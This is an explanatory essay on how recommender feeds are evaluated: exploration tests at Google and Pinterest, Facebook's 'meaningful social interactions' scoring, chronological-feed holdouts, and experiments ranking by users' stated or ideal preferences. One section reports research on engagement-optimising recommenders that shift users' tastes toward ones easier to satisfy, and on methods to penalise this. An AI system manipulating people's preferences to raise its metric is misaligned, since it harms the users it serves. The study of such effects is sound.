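Google tested whether users benefit from a larger video library by hiding a random part of it from some users for four weeks. It counted "satisfied daily active users", the people who visited on a given day and had an interaction that a model predicted they would call satisfying. The number fell, the drop was larger when more videos were hidden, and the loss grew over time.

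The two experiments suggest that exploration eventually helps users, but the second link is indirect because losing random videos is different from gaining new and obscure ones. Su and colleagues also warn that the benefit may level off once the stock of videos is large enough. A six-week test of the Thompson-style ranking provides more direct support. The ranking raised the number of satisfied daily users, and it raised the number of topics people responded to by 1.25%. The measure of satisfied users includes a survey prediction, so it is better than a count of visits, though it can still include habitual visits.

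Pinterest's other paper, *PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), addresses the same question. It found Google's design impractical for Pinterest's purposes, partly because users who can see only a few percent of the content have a worse experience than normal. Pinterest instead limited one group to content made before the experiment started. The other group could also see new content but lost access to an equal amount of content chosen at random, so both groups had the same amount to choose from.

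Pinterest also favours new items directly in the ranking. One method, a simple form of a rule called upper confidence bound, adds a bonus that shrinks as an item gets more views:

$$\text{bonus} = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1 + \beta \times \text{impressions}}}$$

If *α* is 0.2 and *β* is 0.01, a new Pin gets a bonus of 0.2, which falls to 0.1 after 300 impressions and 0.02 after 9,900. The system treats uncertain items as if they were better than estimated until it has more data on them. Unlike Thompson sampling, it does this without a random draw.

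Much of the improvement came from correcting the models, which tended to underestimate new Pins because they relied on records of past engagement that new Pins don't have. During training, the engineers randomly removed some of those records so that the models would rely more on the content itself. More accurate predictions reduce the need to show people Pins they are predicted to dislike.

Between 2024 and 2025, the gain in sessions from new content grew by 24% in North America and 49% elsewhere. Shopping benefited most. In the 2025 comparison, new content raised shopping sessions by 18.5%, more than five times the gain for other sessions in North America. The number of successful content providers also nearly doubled. These gains benefit Pinterest and its merchants, and probably shoppers, but Gudmundsson and colleagues measured sessions and the growth of content, and none of the Google,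 Spotify or Pinterest tests measured whether people's lives improved.

### What exploration does to the people in it

Exploration can interrupt a harmful spiral. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) models a person whose interests change in response to what they see, and asks how quickly those interests move to an extreme. In the model, a recommender that predicts the person perfectly often gets there quickly, because it keeps feeding the strongest interest. The best remedies are to keep showing some items at random and to keep adding new ones to the pool. This is a theoretical result, and it treats users as unaffected by one another, so it can't tell us how much random content would help a teenager whose feed has filled up with videos about self-harm. (The European Commission has looked at this kind of remedy in practice, in assessing TikTok's measures to diversify its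 feed.)

Exploration can also uncover interests that past behaviour hides. Ruth may have watched celebrity clips for years only because nothing better appeared at ten in the evening. In the interview study *What Is Serendipity?* (2025), people described the best unplanned finds as fortuitous, refreshing and enriching.

But the same random choice that shows one person woodworking can show another something dangerous. Stray and colleagues raised the case of showing dieting videos to a user with an eating disorder. Suppose the company wants to learn whether users with such disorders endorse dieting videos less than other videos. By the earlier calculation, it needs 1,530 answers from this group for each option. At a 1% response rate, it would have to show them dieting videos 153,000 times. Even then, it would know only whether they endorsed the videos, and some might do so because of the disorder.

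A bandit that averages over all viewers does no better, because a video that pleases 99 people and harms one will score well. It makes more sense to use existing medical evidence to rule out some items and explore only among the rest. Pinterest similarly removes Pins that break its rules before choosing which new ones to test. Such filtering protects people only from harms the company already knows about.

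Exploration can also drive people away. Ordinary bandit models assume that the user always stays for the next round. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (2022) lets dissatisfied users leave for good, so a bad guess can lose the company every later visit as well as the current one. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), simulated users who saw only random items began to leave after about 30 items, and all had gone by about 80. The researchers chose the leaving rates, so these numbers only illustrate the risk and are not a measurement of it.

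Departures also distort what the company learns. Suppose it tries a new kind of video on 100 people. Thirty dislike it so much that they leave, and 42 of the remaining 70 endorse it in a survey the next week. The company measures 60% approval, but only 42% of the people who tried the videos approved of them.

Users don't usually get to choose whether to take part in exploration. Google's four-week test gave a deliberately smaller library to 5% of the traffic on a service with billions of users, which is probably tens of millions of people. The harm to each was presumably small, but the benefit went mostly to other people, because a company explores on some users to improve the feed for everyone.

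One alternative is to let people turn exploration on. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) tests a system with such a switch. Turning it on made recommendations more varied and surprising, but standard methods were substantially better at finding relevant items. A switch is a fair way to offer novelty to people who want it, but it is less useful for learning what everyone wants, because few people use controls and those who choose exploration probably enjoy unfamiliar things more than most. A company could also explore with all users unless they opt out, or explore less late at night and on sensitive topics, though each of these protections would slow learning.

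### When exposure changes what people want

The pasta and bread example assumed that each video had a fixed rate of approval. But suppose Ruth endorses 40% of the woodworking videos in her first week and 70% after two months. The feed may have got better at picking woodworking videos that suit her, or it may have given her a taste for woodworking, in which case exploration has changed the approval rate it was supposed to measure.

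An algorithm that plans ahead to maximise engagement over months can increase it by changing people's tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy, even if nobody designed it to. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to predict such changes before a company launches a new recommender, and to discourage them.

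Their method first trains a model on past interactions to predict how people's preferences would develop under the new recommender. It then compares the result with changes the designers consider safe. One comparison is with the preferences people started with. The other is with the preferences they would have developed on a feed of random items, which Carroll and colleagues call natural shifts. The recommender then tries to maximise a sum:

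$$r(\text{current preferences}) + \nu_1\, r(\text{initial preferences}) + \nu_2\, r(\text{natural preferences})$$

Each *r* is how much the person would engage with the recommended items if they had those preferences, and the *ν*s are weights. A feed scores well only if the person would also have liked it before it changed them.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users. Without the extra terms, a recommender that planned ahead scored 7.49 on current preferences but −0.08 on initial ones and −1.09 on natural ones. It had made users like things they would originally have been indifferent to or disliked. With the extra terms, the three scores were 5.28, 6.21 and 4.57. Engagement, measured by the score on current preferences, was therefore about 30% lower, a loss the paper describes as slight. A recommender that didn't plan ahead scored 5.71, and compared with that the loss is only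 about 8%. That recommender also shifted preferences, though less, so avoiding long-term planning would not solve the problem.

The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and they acknowledge that not every setting will do so. Real users' preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, which the simulated users didn't have. So the experiment shows that the method can work when manipulation is rewarded, but not how often that happens.

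The main objection is that some changes in preference are a form of learning. In the invented numbers below, all three terms have equal weight, and each row shows a feed's scores after several months.

| Feed | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar pop songs | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Outrage clips | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Jazz | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

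A recommender optimised only for engagement favours the outrage clips and the jazz over the pop songs. With a penalty for shifting preferences, it chooses the pop songs, which keeps the user from acquiring a taste for outrage but also from coming to love jazz. The penalty doesn't distinguish between these changes because it measures how far preferences have moved, not whether the person is better off as a result.

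Carroll and colleagues accept much of this. They say their list of safe changes is incomplete, their method will penalise some harmless recommenders, and nobody wants a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed. They think this caution is reasonable until we have a better account of which changes are good. Their caution seems right for an algorithm that plans months ahead, where the risk of manipulation is greatest, but it would be a poor rule for a service that people use to learn.

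Using a random feed as the natural baseline is also debatable, because its content depends on what people upload. If half of the uploads are outrage clips, a random feed would encourage outrage too, and the method would treat the result as natural.

A company could instead go by the tastes people want to have, as in the earlier discussion of ideal preference, but it would have to ask them both before and after their tastes change. Asking only afterwards is risky because someone who has acquired a taste for outrage may be glad to have it. Asking beforehand works only for changes people can imagine, and someone who has never heard jazz is unlikely to ask for it.

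## What happened when platforms changed their objectives

Several large platforms have changed what their feeds optimise and measured the effect. Outsiders know about these changes from executives' public accounts, leaked internal documents, and what staff said at a workshop summarised by Cunningham and colleagues. The companies ran nearly all the tests themselves and mostly measured use, so the records are better evidence of whether a change kept people coming back than of whether it benefited them.

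### Early losses and later gains

Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos to maximise clicks. It then switched to a combination of clicks and watch time, which gives a video less credit if people leave after a few seconds. It later lowered the scores of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Facebook tested removing such penalties in its holdout with fewer quality terms.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
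|---|---|---|
| YouTube adds watch time to clicks (2012) | Clicks fell | Retention rose |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a comparison group after three months |
| Facebook removes some quality terms for a random group | Views up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower than other users' after two years |

In all three cases the early result was misleading, so a company that relied on short launch tests would have made the wrong decision. At Facebook, the terms that mattered most were the penalties on clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertising.

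A later gain can take a long time to make up for an early loss. Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for YouTube's eventual gain from demoting trashy videos. Suppose watch time was 0.25% lower on average for three months and 0.1% higher from then on. YouTube would need another seven and a half months to make up the lost viewing. A manager with a six-month target would have cancelled the change.

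The 2012 switch also just replaced one kind of engagement with another. Ruth's two regretted hours would count for more under the new objective than under the old one.

Cunningham (2023) explains in *Ranking by engagement* why demoting bad content can bring people back. Engagement measures how good something looks at first sight. He writes that if shoppers could judge apples only by their appearance, shops would sell apples that look delicious but have little taste.

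He also sketches a model of how publishers respond. Each headline has an appeal *s*. Readers who click get a reward of *s* if the story is true and nothing if it is false. Honest publishers can only use headlines that fit their true stories, while dishonest ones can invent any headline they like. The dishonest publishers crowd into the most appealing headlines until readers become so suspicious that extra appeal wins no extra clicks. Above that point, every headline offers the same expected reward, *κ*:

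$$s \times \text{share of such headlines that are true} = \kappa$$

If *κ* is 2, all headlines with an appeal of 2 are true, half of those with an appeal of 4 are true, and a quarter of those with an appeal of 8 are true. Readers click on all three kinds equally often, so click rates don't help the platform find the false ones. If the platform removed the false stories some other way, the average reward for clicking on a headline with an appeal of 8 would rise from 2 to 8, which would give readers a better reason to return.

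### Chronological feeds over the long run

Long-running holdouts, which keep some users on a chronological feed, give a rough idea of how much engagement ranking is worth to platforms. Cunningham reports that people with engagement-ranked feeds typically have 1 to 9% higher long-run daily use and spend 10 to 99% more time. Time rises much more than daily use, so ranking mostly seems to lengthen the visits of people who would have come anyway. That could mean the feed is better, or that it produces more evenings like Ruth's.

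In a 2018 Facebook test, a semi-chronological feed reduced time spent by 3% after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the test ended. The feed also cut interactions such as comments by about 20%. Experiments in 2020 ran for three months and found larger falls in time spent.

These holdouts understate the effect of switching everyone to a chronological feed. Somebody in a small chronological group still gets likes and replies from friends on the ranked feed, and would lose some of them if those friends switched too. Chronological feeds can also have weaker quality control. In Twitter's chronological group, the rate of "marginally abusive" posts was about 8% higher than on the normal feed. A chronological feed is therefore a poor stand-in for one that optimises wellbeing.

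### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The News Feed change Facebook announced in January 2018 is the best-documented attempt to make wellbeing part of a feed's objective. In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018) described the aim as a feed more about connecting with people and "less about consuming media in isolation". Zuckerberg cited research finding that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for people than interacting with others.

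Internal documents show that Facebook had a second motive. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021) reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. People were also writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users might eventually stop using Facebook. An employee connected the two motives in a training video, saying that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

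Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Staff put the first version together in just over a month, according to Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, which draws on documents that CNN obtained. Each interaction with a post earned points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

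Accepting an event invitation earned 15 points according to CNN and 30 according to the Journal. Facebook counted a comment as significant if it had at least about five different words, so a long insult earned as many points as a long condolence. Facebook then multiplied the points based on how close the two people were, for example by 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

Suppose a friend's holiday photo gets 100 likes and 10 significant comments, all from friends, whose interactions count in full. It scores 100 + 300 = 400 points. An article about abortion gets 20 likes, 20 "angry" reactions, 10 plain reshares and 30 significant comments, which score 20 + 100 + 50 + 900 = 1,070 points before the multiplier. The multiplier reduces this to 321 points if the people arguing are strangers, which puts the article below the photo, but only to 535 if they are members of the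 same group, which puts it above. The lower multiplier for strangers therefore gave friends' posts some protection, but not when people argued with others they knew.

### Why the new objective was still engagement

MSI gave points only for engagement and did not measure how people felt. Facebook had replaced wellbeing with a proxy that research associated with it, then replaced that proxy with counts of button clicks and words. In early 2018 Mosseri told a conference that Facebook was still trying to work out how to measure meaningful interactions, and Inverse quoted him as saying the metric was "definitely evolving".

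Facebook consulted users about the points by surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to Metz. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. A researcher interviewed by CNN said the surveys did not cover the content of the posts or comments.

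Facebook also used experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments. Staff used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after getting more feedback. This is a sensible way to find out what encourages posting, but it would also give a high value to a comment that provokes an angry reply if that comment led to more posting.

The evidence about comments also came from the feed before the change. Even if a typical comment between friends in 2017 was good for both of them, the extra comments that a new formula attracts may be different. Once the feed was optimised for comments, the average effect of the old comments was no longer a reliable guide to the effect of the new ones.

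### What happened to use and wellbeing

Time spent on Facebook fell by 50 million hours a day before the 2018 change, although people often link the two. Facebook (2018) attributed the fall to changes in the last quarter of 2017, including showing fewer viral videos. BBC's *Facebook users spending less time online* put the drop at about 5%. Across 1.4 billion daily users, that is roughly two minutes per person per day.

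Facebook's revenue still rose 47% from the same quarter a year before. This is weak evidence that the change was good for business, because Facebook also had 14% more daily users, and nobody knows what revenue would have been without the change. Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* reported that daily users in the United States and Canada fell for the first time in the company's history. News Sniffer's *Facebook Aims to Soothe Wall Street Over News Feed Changes* quoted Zuckerberg's argument to analysts that people will put up with advertising to see things they care about.

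MSI raised several measures of use. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users, although time on the platform declined. According to an internal note from November 2019, however, likes, comments, revenue and time spent looking at the feed all rose during 2018. Both accounts can be right if people spent less time elsewhere on Facebook, for example watching videos.

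The gains didn't hold everywhere or for long. By April 2018, MSI was reducing daily use among Android users in India, and by September Facebook had chosen 11 countries in which to combine MSI with more video. By early 2019, its ranking team had concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

Facebook also tested the claim about wellbeing. A 2018 survey of 100,000 people compared users who had the recent MSI changes with a group that had gone without them for six months, and found no difference in general wellbeing. If the respondents were split evenly, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.018 standard deviations. Even with only 5,000 people in the group without the changes, it could have detected a difference of about 0.04 standard deviations. On a 0-to-10 life-satisfaction scale with a standard deviation of 2, both differences are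 less than a tenth of a point. The changes are therefore unlikely to have caused a large average benefit or harm to users, at least of the kind that shows up when two groups of viewers have different feeds.

In another 2018 test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction with the product rose by 0.5%. But Hagey and Horwitz report that when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse. Three years after the change, Stray and colleagues noted that Facebook had published no information on the change's outcomes, although the effects could have been large because Facebook had so many users.

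### How publishers and parties adapted

In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that its new formula was helping divisive posts spread while articles on animals and self-care struggled. He cited a post about things that white people say, which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. He said his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

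Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's own analysis that November supported part of what he said. Posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and the pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and sites. An upsetting story might attract both clicks and negative comments without one causing the other, but publishers still gained from provoking people.

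Outside observers described a similar shift. Nieman Lab (2021) cited a 2019 report that found that articles on abortion, religion and guns did well after the change, and that the "angry" reaction dominated many publishers' pages.

Political parties told Facebook's researchers that they had adapted too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had changed policy positions to do better on Facebook. Researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

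We should be cautious about how much of this to blame on MSI. A party that campaigns viciously has good reason to blame an algorithm. Insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the Catalan clashes of autumn 2017, but the clashes alone could explain the increase. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. The parties' accounts are better evidence about incentives than about the size of the effect, and on incentives they match the analysis of publishers.

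Adaptation by publishers and parties is also hard to detect with a holdout, a group of users who keep the old feed. Suppose 10% of the posts people see are angry before a change. Publishers then produce more angry posts, and the share rises to 20% in the new feed and 15% in the old one, because both draw on the same supply. The experiment will measure a difference of 5 percentage points, although the share rose by 10 points in most people's feeds. Facebook's survey could have missed harm to wellbeing for the same reason.

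### How Facebook changed the formula again

Facebook's data scientists traced much of the trouble to reshares, in which misinformation, toxicity and violence were unusually common. One part of the ranking formula, "downstream MSI", favoured a post if the model predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. A post could therefore rank high in a user's feed because it was likely to start arguments among strangers. In tests, reducing this effect for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

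Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed applying it more widely. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI had served as a stand-in for wellbeing, but Facebook was now judging proposals to protect users by whether they reduced MSI.

Facebook changed the weight of the "angry" reaction separately. *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'*, a Washington Post article reprinted in Machine Learning Times, reported that Facebook's researchers confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting the reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. A proposal that year to give reactions less weight failed at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. In 2020 Facebook cut "angry" from 5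 points to 1.5, then planned to cut it to zero. It chose between zero and half a point partly based on which would be easier to defend in public.

Cutting the weight of angry reactions to zero may have mattered less than the headlines suggested. In the abortion article example, removing the points for 20 angry reactions lowers the article's score within a group from 535 to 485, which is still higher than the photo's 400. Most of the article's points come from comments.

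In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. According to an internal description, the company removed "all weight" that raised a political post because of those two predictions. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge, said the disadvantages of relying on engagement for such sensitive subjects had come to outweigh the benefits. Meta's explanation that year, quoted by Social Media Today, was that users didn't want politics and fighting to take over their experience. Engagement figures would not have shown this, because people interact a lot with political posts they would prefer not to see.

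### What ranking changes do to people's experiences

At the workshop, participants from seven platforms compared these results with private ones from other companies. They largely agreed that ranking by engagement brings people back, and that quality scores and some survey predictions can increase return visits further. They also found that ranking changes can alter what people report seeing and experiencing, but rarely measurably affect wellbeing or political attitudes.

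After one to six months, the effect on wellbeing and attitudes was usually below 0.05 standard deviations, which is an average change of less than a tenth of a point on the same life-satisfaction scale. An average this small could mean that almost nobody was affected, or that one person in twenty moved by two points. Some platforms told the workshop that effects often differed a lot by country, age or amount of use, while others had found them fairly uniform.

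Narrower goals were easier to reach. In one experiment, Instagram found that recent changes had made reported bullying less severe but no less common. Hiding like counts reduced negative comparisons with other people by 2% but did not change general wellbeing. One platform found it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but found it very hard to make teenagers happier overall.

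This suggests that companies should choose outcomes that a feed can plausibly change. A teenager who gets fewer messages from adults she doesn't know is better off even if her reported life satisfaction stays the same. A company that required an improvement in general wellbeing before launching a protection against such messages would probably never launch it.

### X and "unregretted" time

Elon Musk, who bought Twitter (now X) in 2022, has described its goal as maximising "unregretted" user time. At least as stated, this is close to judging time by whether users endorse it afterwards, a standard that Ruth's evening failed.

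The ranking formula in the code X released in 2026 has no term for regret. Its closest substitutes are predictions of actions such as pressing "not interested" or blocking an account. These catch only posts that annoy people immediately, so the formula would score Ruth's evening as a success.

The formula could still be consistent with the goal if X used surveys of regret to judge launches and adjust the weights. Outsiders can't tell from the ranking code whether X does this, because launch decisions happen outside it. To find out whether unregretted time has risen, they would need to know how X defines regret, whom it surveys and how the answers have changed.

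### Do value policies pay for themselves?

Advocates of better objectives often argue that companies would profit from them in the long run. Pinterest helped produce a guide based on the workshop, and its practical applications included both tuning feeds for emotional wellbeing and improving retention, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*. The cases above support the advocates' argument in the case of clickbait and trashy videos. Cunningham adds that a newer Facebook prompt, which asks people whether they want more posts like the one shown, apparently raised both retention and many measures of quality.

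The argument fails for much of what he calls sensitive content, such as nudity, abuse, hate speech and hyper-partisan politics. He reports that demoting it often reduces retention. Unlike a misleading headline, which disappoints the people who click on it, a furious partisan post often gives them what they wanted.

A simple formula shows why the two kinds of content differ. For each post, let *R* be how much seeing it adds to a user's retention, *E* its predicted engagement and *Q* its quality. In a basic linear model, giving quality a small positive weight in an engagement-ranked feed raises retention if

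$$\rho_{RQ} > \rho_{RE} \times \rho_{EQ}$$

where each *ρ* is the correlation between two of them. Suppose engagement has a correlation of 0.3 with retention and −0.3 with quality. The right-hand side is then −0.09, so a quality term helps even if quality and retention are unrelated overall. Low-quality posts get more engagement than others in this example, which ought to make them better at bringing people back. If they are no better, they must be worse than other posts with the same predicted engagement.

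If sensitive content has a correlation of +0.3 with engagement, demoting it reduces retention whenever its correlation with retention is above 0.09. Companies still demote such content, partly on principle and partly to satisfy advertisers, app stores and regulators. Retention alone can't explain how much they spend on content moderation. Cunningham estimates that this spending is often around 5% of a platform's total costs, while the effect on retention is typically 0.1% or less.

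Surveys don't necessarily solve this problem, because a company can't assume that what users endorse, what is true and what brings them back will coincide. In his experience, survey answers usually correlate with engagement and often conflict with independent measures of quality, because people rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". But misinformation got fewer views when Facebook tested "worth your time" predictions in 2020.

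The policies that outsiders hear about also make the business case look stronger than it is, because a change that reduces engagement too much may never launch, as Zuckerberg's condition for Stepanov's proposal shows. Most changes that do launch will therefore appear commercially worthwhile, regardless of how the full set of staff proposals performed.

Published tests can exaggerate the gains in a similar way. Suppose a company tested many changes like the one Bakhshi and colleagues studied, each of which truly increased sessions by 0.015%, with the same margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. Only about one test in five would show a significant gain, and the average measured gain in those tests would be 0.033%, more than twice the true effect. If the company published only those tests, readers would correctly conclude that the changes increased sessions but would overestimate the increase.

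Leaked documents have a different bias, because a whistleblower and then journalists selected them. They do include failures that a company would not have announced, and staff wrote them for colleagues rather than for the public. Gizmodo, which published some of the ranking documents, called them "unfiltered, if fragmented". The Journal and CNN used overlapping material, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The memos are strong evidence of what Facebook's staff knew and proposed, and of what Zuckerberg accepted, but much weaker evidence that a ranking formula changed a country's politics.

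Staff may also give official reasons instead of real ones. Cunningham says that Facebook told News Feed engineers in 2020 to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to refer only to users' preferences. A memo that cites users' preferences as the reason for demoting content may therefore omit the real reason.

The workshop partly protects against these problems, because staff from competing companies compared results. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, someone who had worked on these questions at Facebook said that many other companies had found the same things. But platforms that send staff to a workshop on alternatives to engagement are probably more interested in those alternatives than most platforms are. Most of the platforms there already used item-level surveys, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the use of surveys as recommendation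 signals "far from pervasive".

Independent researchers can reduce these biases if a company lets them help design a test before anyone knows the result. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes one such collaboration, in which researchers from several universities worked with Meta for two years on a version of Facebook's feed that responds to users' feedback over several months. Only people who choose to take part get the new ranking, and they may care more about their feeds than the average user.

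## Experiments that give people the feed they say they want

Companies' own tests mostly measure whether people come back. Outside researchers have asked people what they want to see, given it to them, and then asked what they think of it. This resembles the earlier idea of giving Ruth her history lectures for a month and then asking about her evenings. Most of the experiments so far have been much shorter than a month, and the largest gave each person a single article.

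### One article, chosen in two ways

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared recommendations based on what people actually want with those based on what they would ideally want. They first showed 898 people 52 social media posts linking to news articles. For each post, people rated on a 100-point scale how much they "actually" wanted to read the article and how much they would "ideally" want to. They also rated how likely they were to read it now and how likely they were to save it for later.

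The researchers then trained models to predict people's actual and ideal ratings of ten articles from their "now" and "later" answers about the other 42. The models were only moderately accurate. The article a model ranked first was among the person's top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick.

The main experiment had 6,488 new participants, and the researchers registered their predictions and analysis in advance. Each participant rated the 42 posts and was then recommended one of the ten articles: the one they were predicted to actually want most, the one they were predicted to ideally want most, or a random one. Everyone read the recommended article, even those who had turned it down. Most questions used a seven-point scale.

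The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal models would have picked different articles. Its last column comes from the paper's test statistics, assuming the two groups were about the same size.

| Measure | Actual | Ideal | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% | |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 | −0.26 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 | +0.37 |
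| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 | +0.20 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 | +0.32 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 | +0.10 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 | +0.09 |

People enjoyed the "ideal" article less than the "actual" one but thought it did them more good. Ten of the eleven registered predictions held. The one that failed was that people who got the "actual" article would be more interested in reading similar ones. Both kinds of recommendation beat the random article on every measure, so following people's "actual" preferences is better for them than ignoring their preferences altogether.

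The biggest gains were on the questions closest to what the "ideal" model was predicting. In one of the paper's examples, this model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the "actual" model was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal. Readers could be expected to say the finance tips had left them better off, but nobody checked whether they later saved any money. The smallest effects were on paying for the service and using it again, which are further from what the model predicted and would matter most to a company. Both of those questions were hypothetical.

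The loss of clicks is also uncertain. Participants chose between the recommended article and a random one from the same ten, and 48% chose the random article over the one they were supposed to want most. A platform with years of viewing history could probably tempt people much more effectively, so it would lose more clicks by switching to ideal preferences. The researchers also picked the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed so much. On more ordinary articles the two models would agree more often, so switching would bring a smaller benefit and lose fewer clicks.

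Making everyone read the article prevents one kind of bias, but on a real feed people get no benefit from articles they skip. For a rough estimate that accounts for this, we can subtract 1 from each article's average rating, so that the lowest rating counts as no benefit, and multiply the result by the share of people who chose the article. For feeling better off, the "actual" article scores 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14 and the "ideal" one 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16, which is nearly the same. For time well spent, the "actual" article scores higher, at 1.49 to 1.30. This estimate ignores the value of whatever people do instead of reading, which for Ruth might be sleeping.

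One unpredicted result suggests that people can become more willing to read such articles. Among people who had turned down the recommendation but read the article anyway, those who read the "ideal" article were more inclined to read similar ones than those who read the "actual" article. There was no such difference among people who had chosen their article. The contrast between those who had declined and those who had chosen was only borderline significant (*p* = 0.050), so the finding needs to be replicated.

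### What Twitter users thought of their own feeds

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023 and asked them about tweets the platform had chosen for them. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed, hiding them from view as it did so. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed.

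Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it attacked the other side and how it made them feel about each side.

Tweets in the engagement-ranked feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (by 0.24). Readers felt angrier (by 0.27) and thought worse of their political opponents (by 0.17), but they also felt slightly happier (by 0.12). The results were similar when GPT-4 rated the tweets' anger, partisanship and hostility instead.

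An earlier version of the paper, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, gives these effects in the original units, which are easier to judge. On a scale from 0 ("not at all" angry) to 4, the average tweet's anger rose from 0.35 to 0.55. The share of tweets attacking the other side rose from 8.5% to 11.6%, or about one more hostile tweet in every 32. The standardised figures look larger because they compare the change with differences between people's averages, which vary less than individual tweets do.

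The earlier version also breaks down what people wanted:

| Do you want to see tweets like this? | Chronological | Engagement-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets: yes | 62.6% | 64.8% |
| All tweets: no | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Political tweets: yes | 59.8% | 55.7% |
| Political tweets: no | 16.2% | 22.0% |

Twitter's ranking was therefore slightly better than no ranking at choosing tweets people wanted, but worse at choosing political tweets they wanted. People still wanted more than half of the political tweets it chose, which is a much milder failing than filling the feed with things people hate. In Twitter's own tests, this ranking substantially increased the time people spent on Twitter, but that increase is only weak evidence of how much better they thought the tweets were.

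Replies may explain part of the problem with politics. A later study of the same platform, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found that the feed amplifies engaging posts that conflict with many users' own values, particularly those of Democrats. One possible reason is that Democrats reply to such posts to argue with them, and the algorithm responds by showing them more. The data fit this explanation, but the study has not yet tested whether replying causes the feed to change.

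#### Ranking by what people said

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the answers. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of each person's roughly 20 tweets, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

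A clear drawback of the stated-preference feed was that it reduced partisanship almost entirely by removing tweets from the reader's political opponents, and hostility almost entirely by removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-ranked feed. Readers' feelings about the two sides also didn't differ significantly between the two feeds.

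This conflicts with the audit of two Facebook algorithms described earlier, in which the algorithm trained on more deliberate choices showed less bias against other racial and religious groups. Many people would be ashamed to notice that they avoid posts by members of another religion, but they may be content to avoid posts by members of another party. If so, asking people to think carefully would reduce racial and religious bias but not partisan bias.

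The third feed mostly filtered tweets rather than ranking them. About two of each person's 20 tweets appeared in both of the other feeds, leaving about 18, and people wanted nearly two thirds of those. A typical person therefore had about 11 wanted tweets for ten places, and the one left out was chosen at random. When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the new feed had far fewer hostile tweets and did not increase people's exposure to their own side. A platform could similarly use what people say they want to determine which posts are acceptable, then use a quality signal to choose among them.

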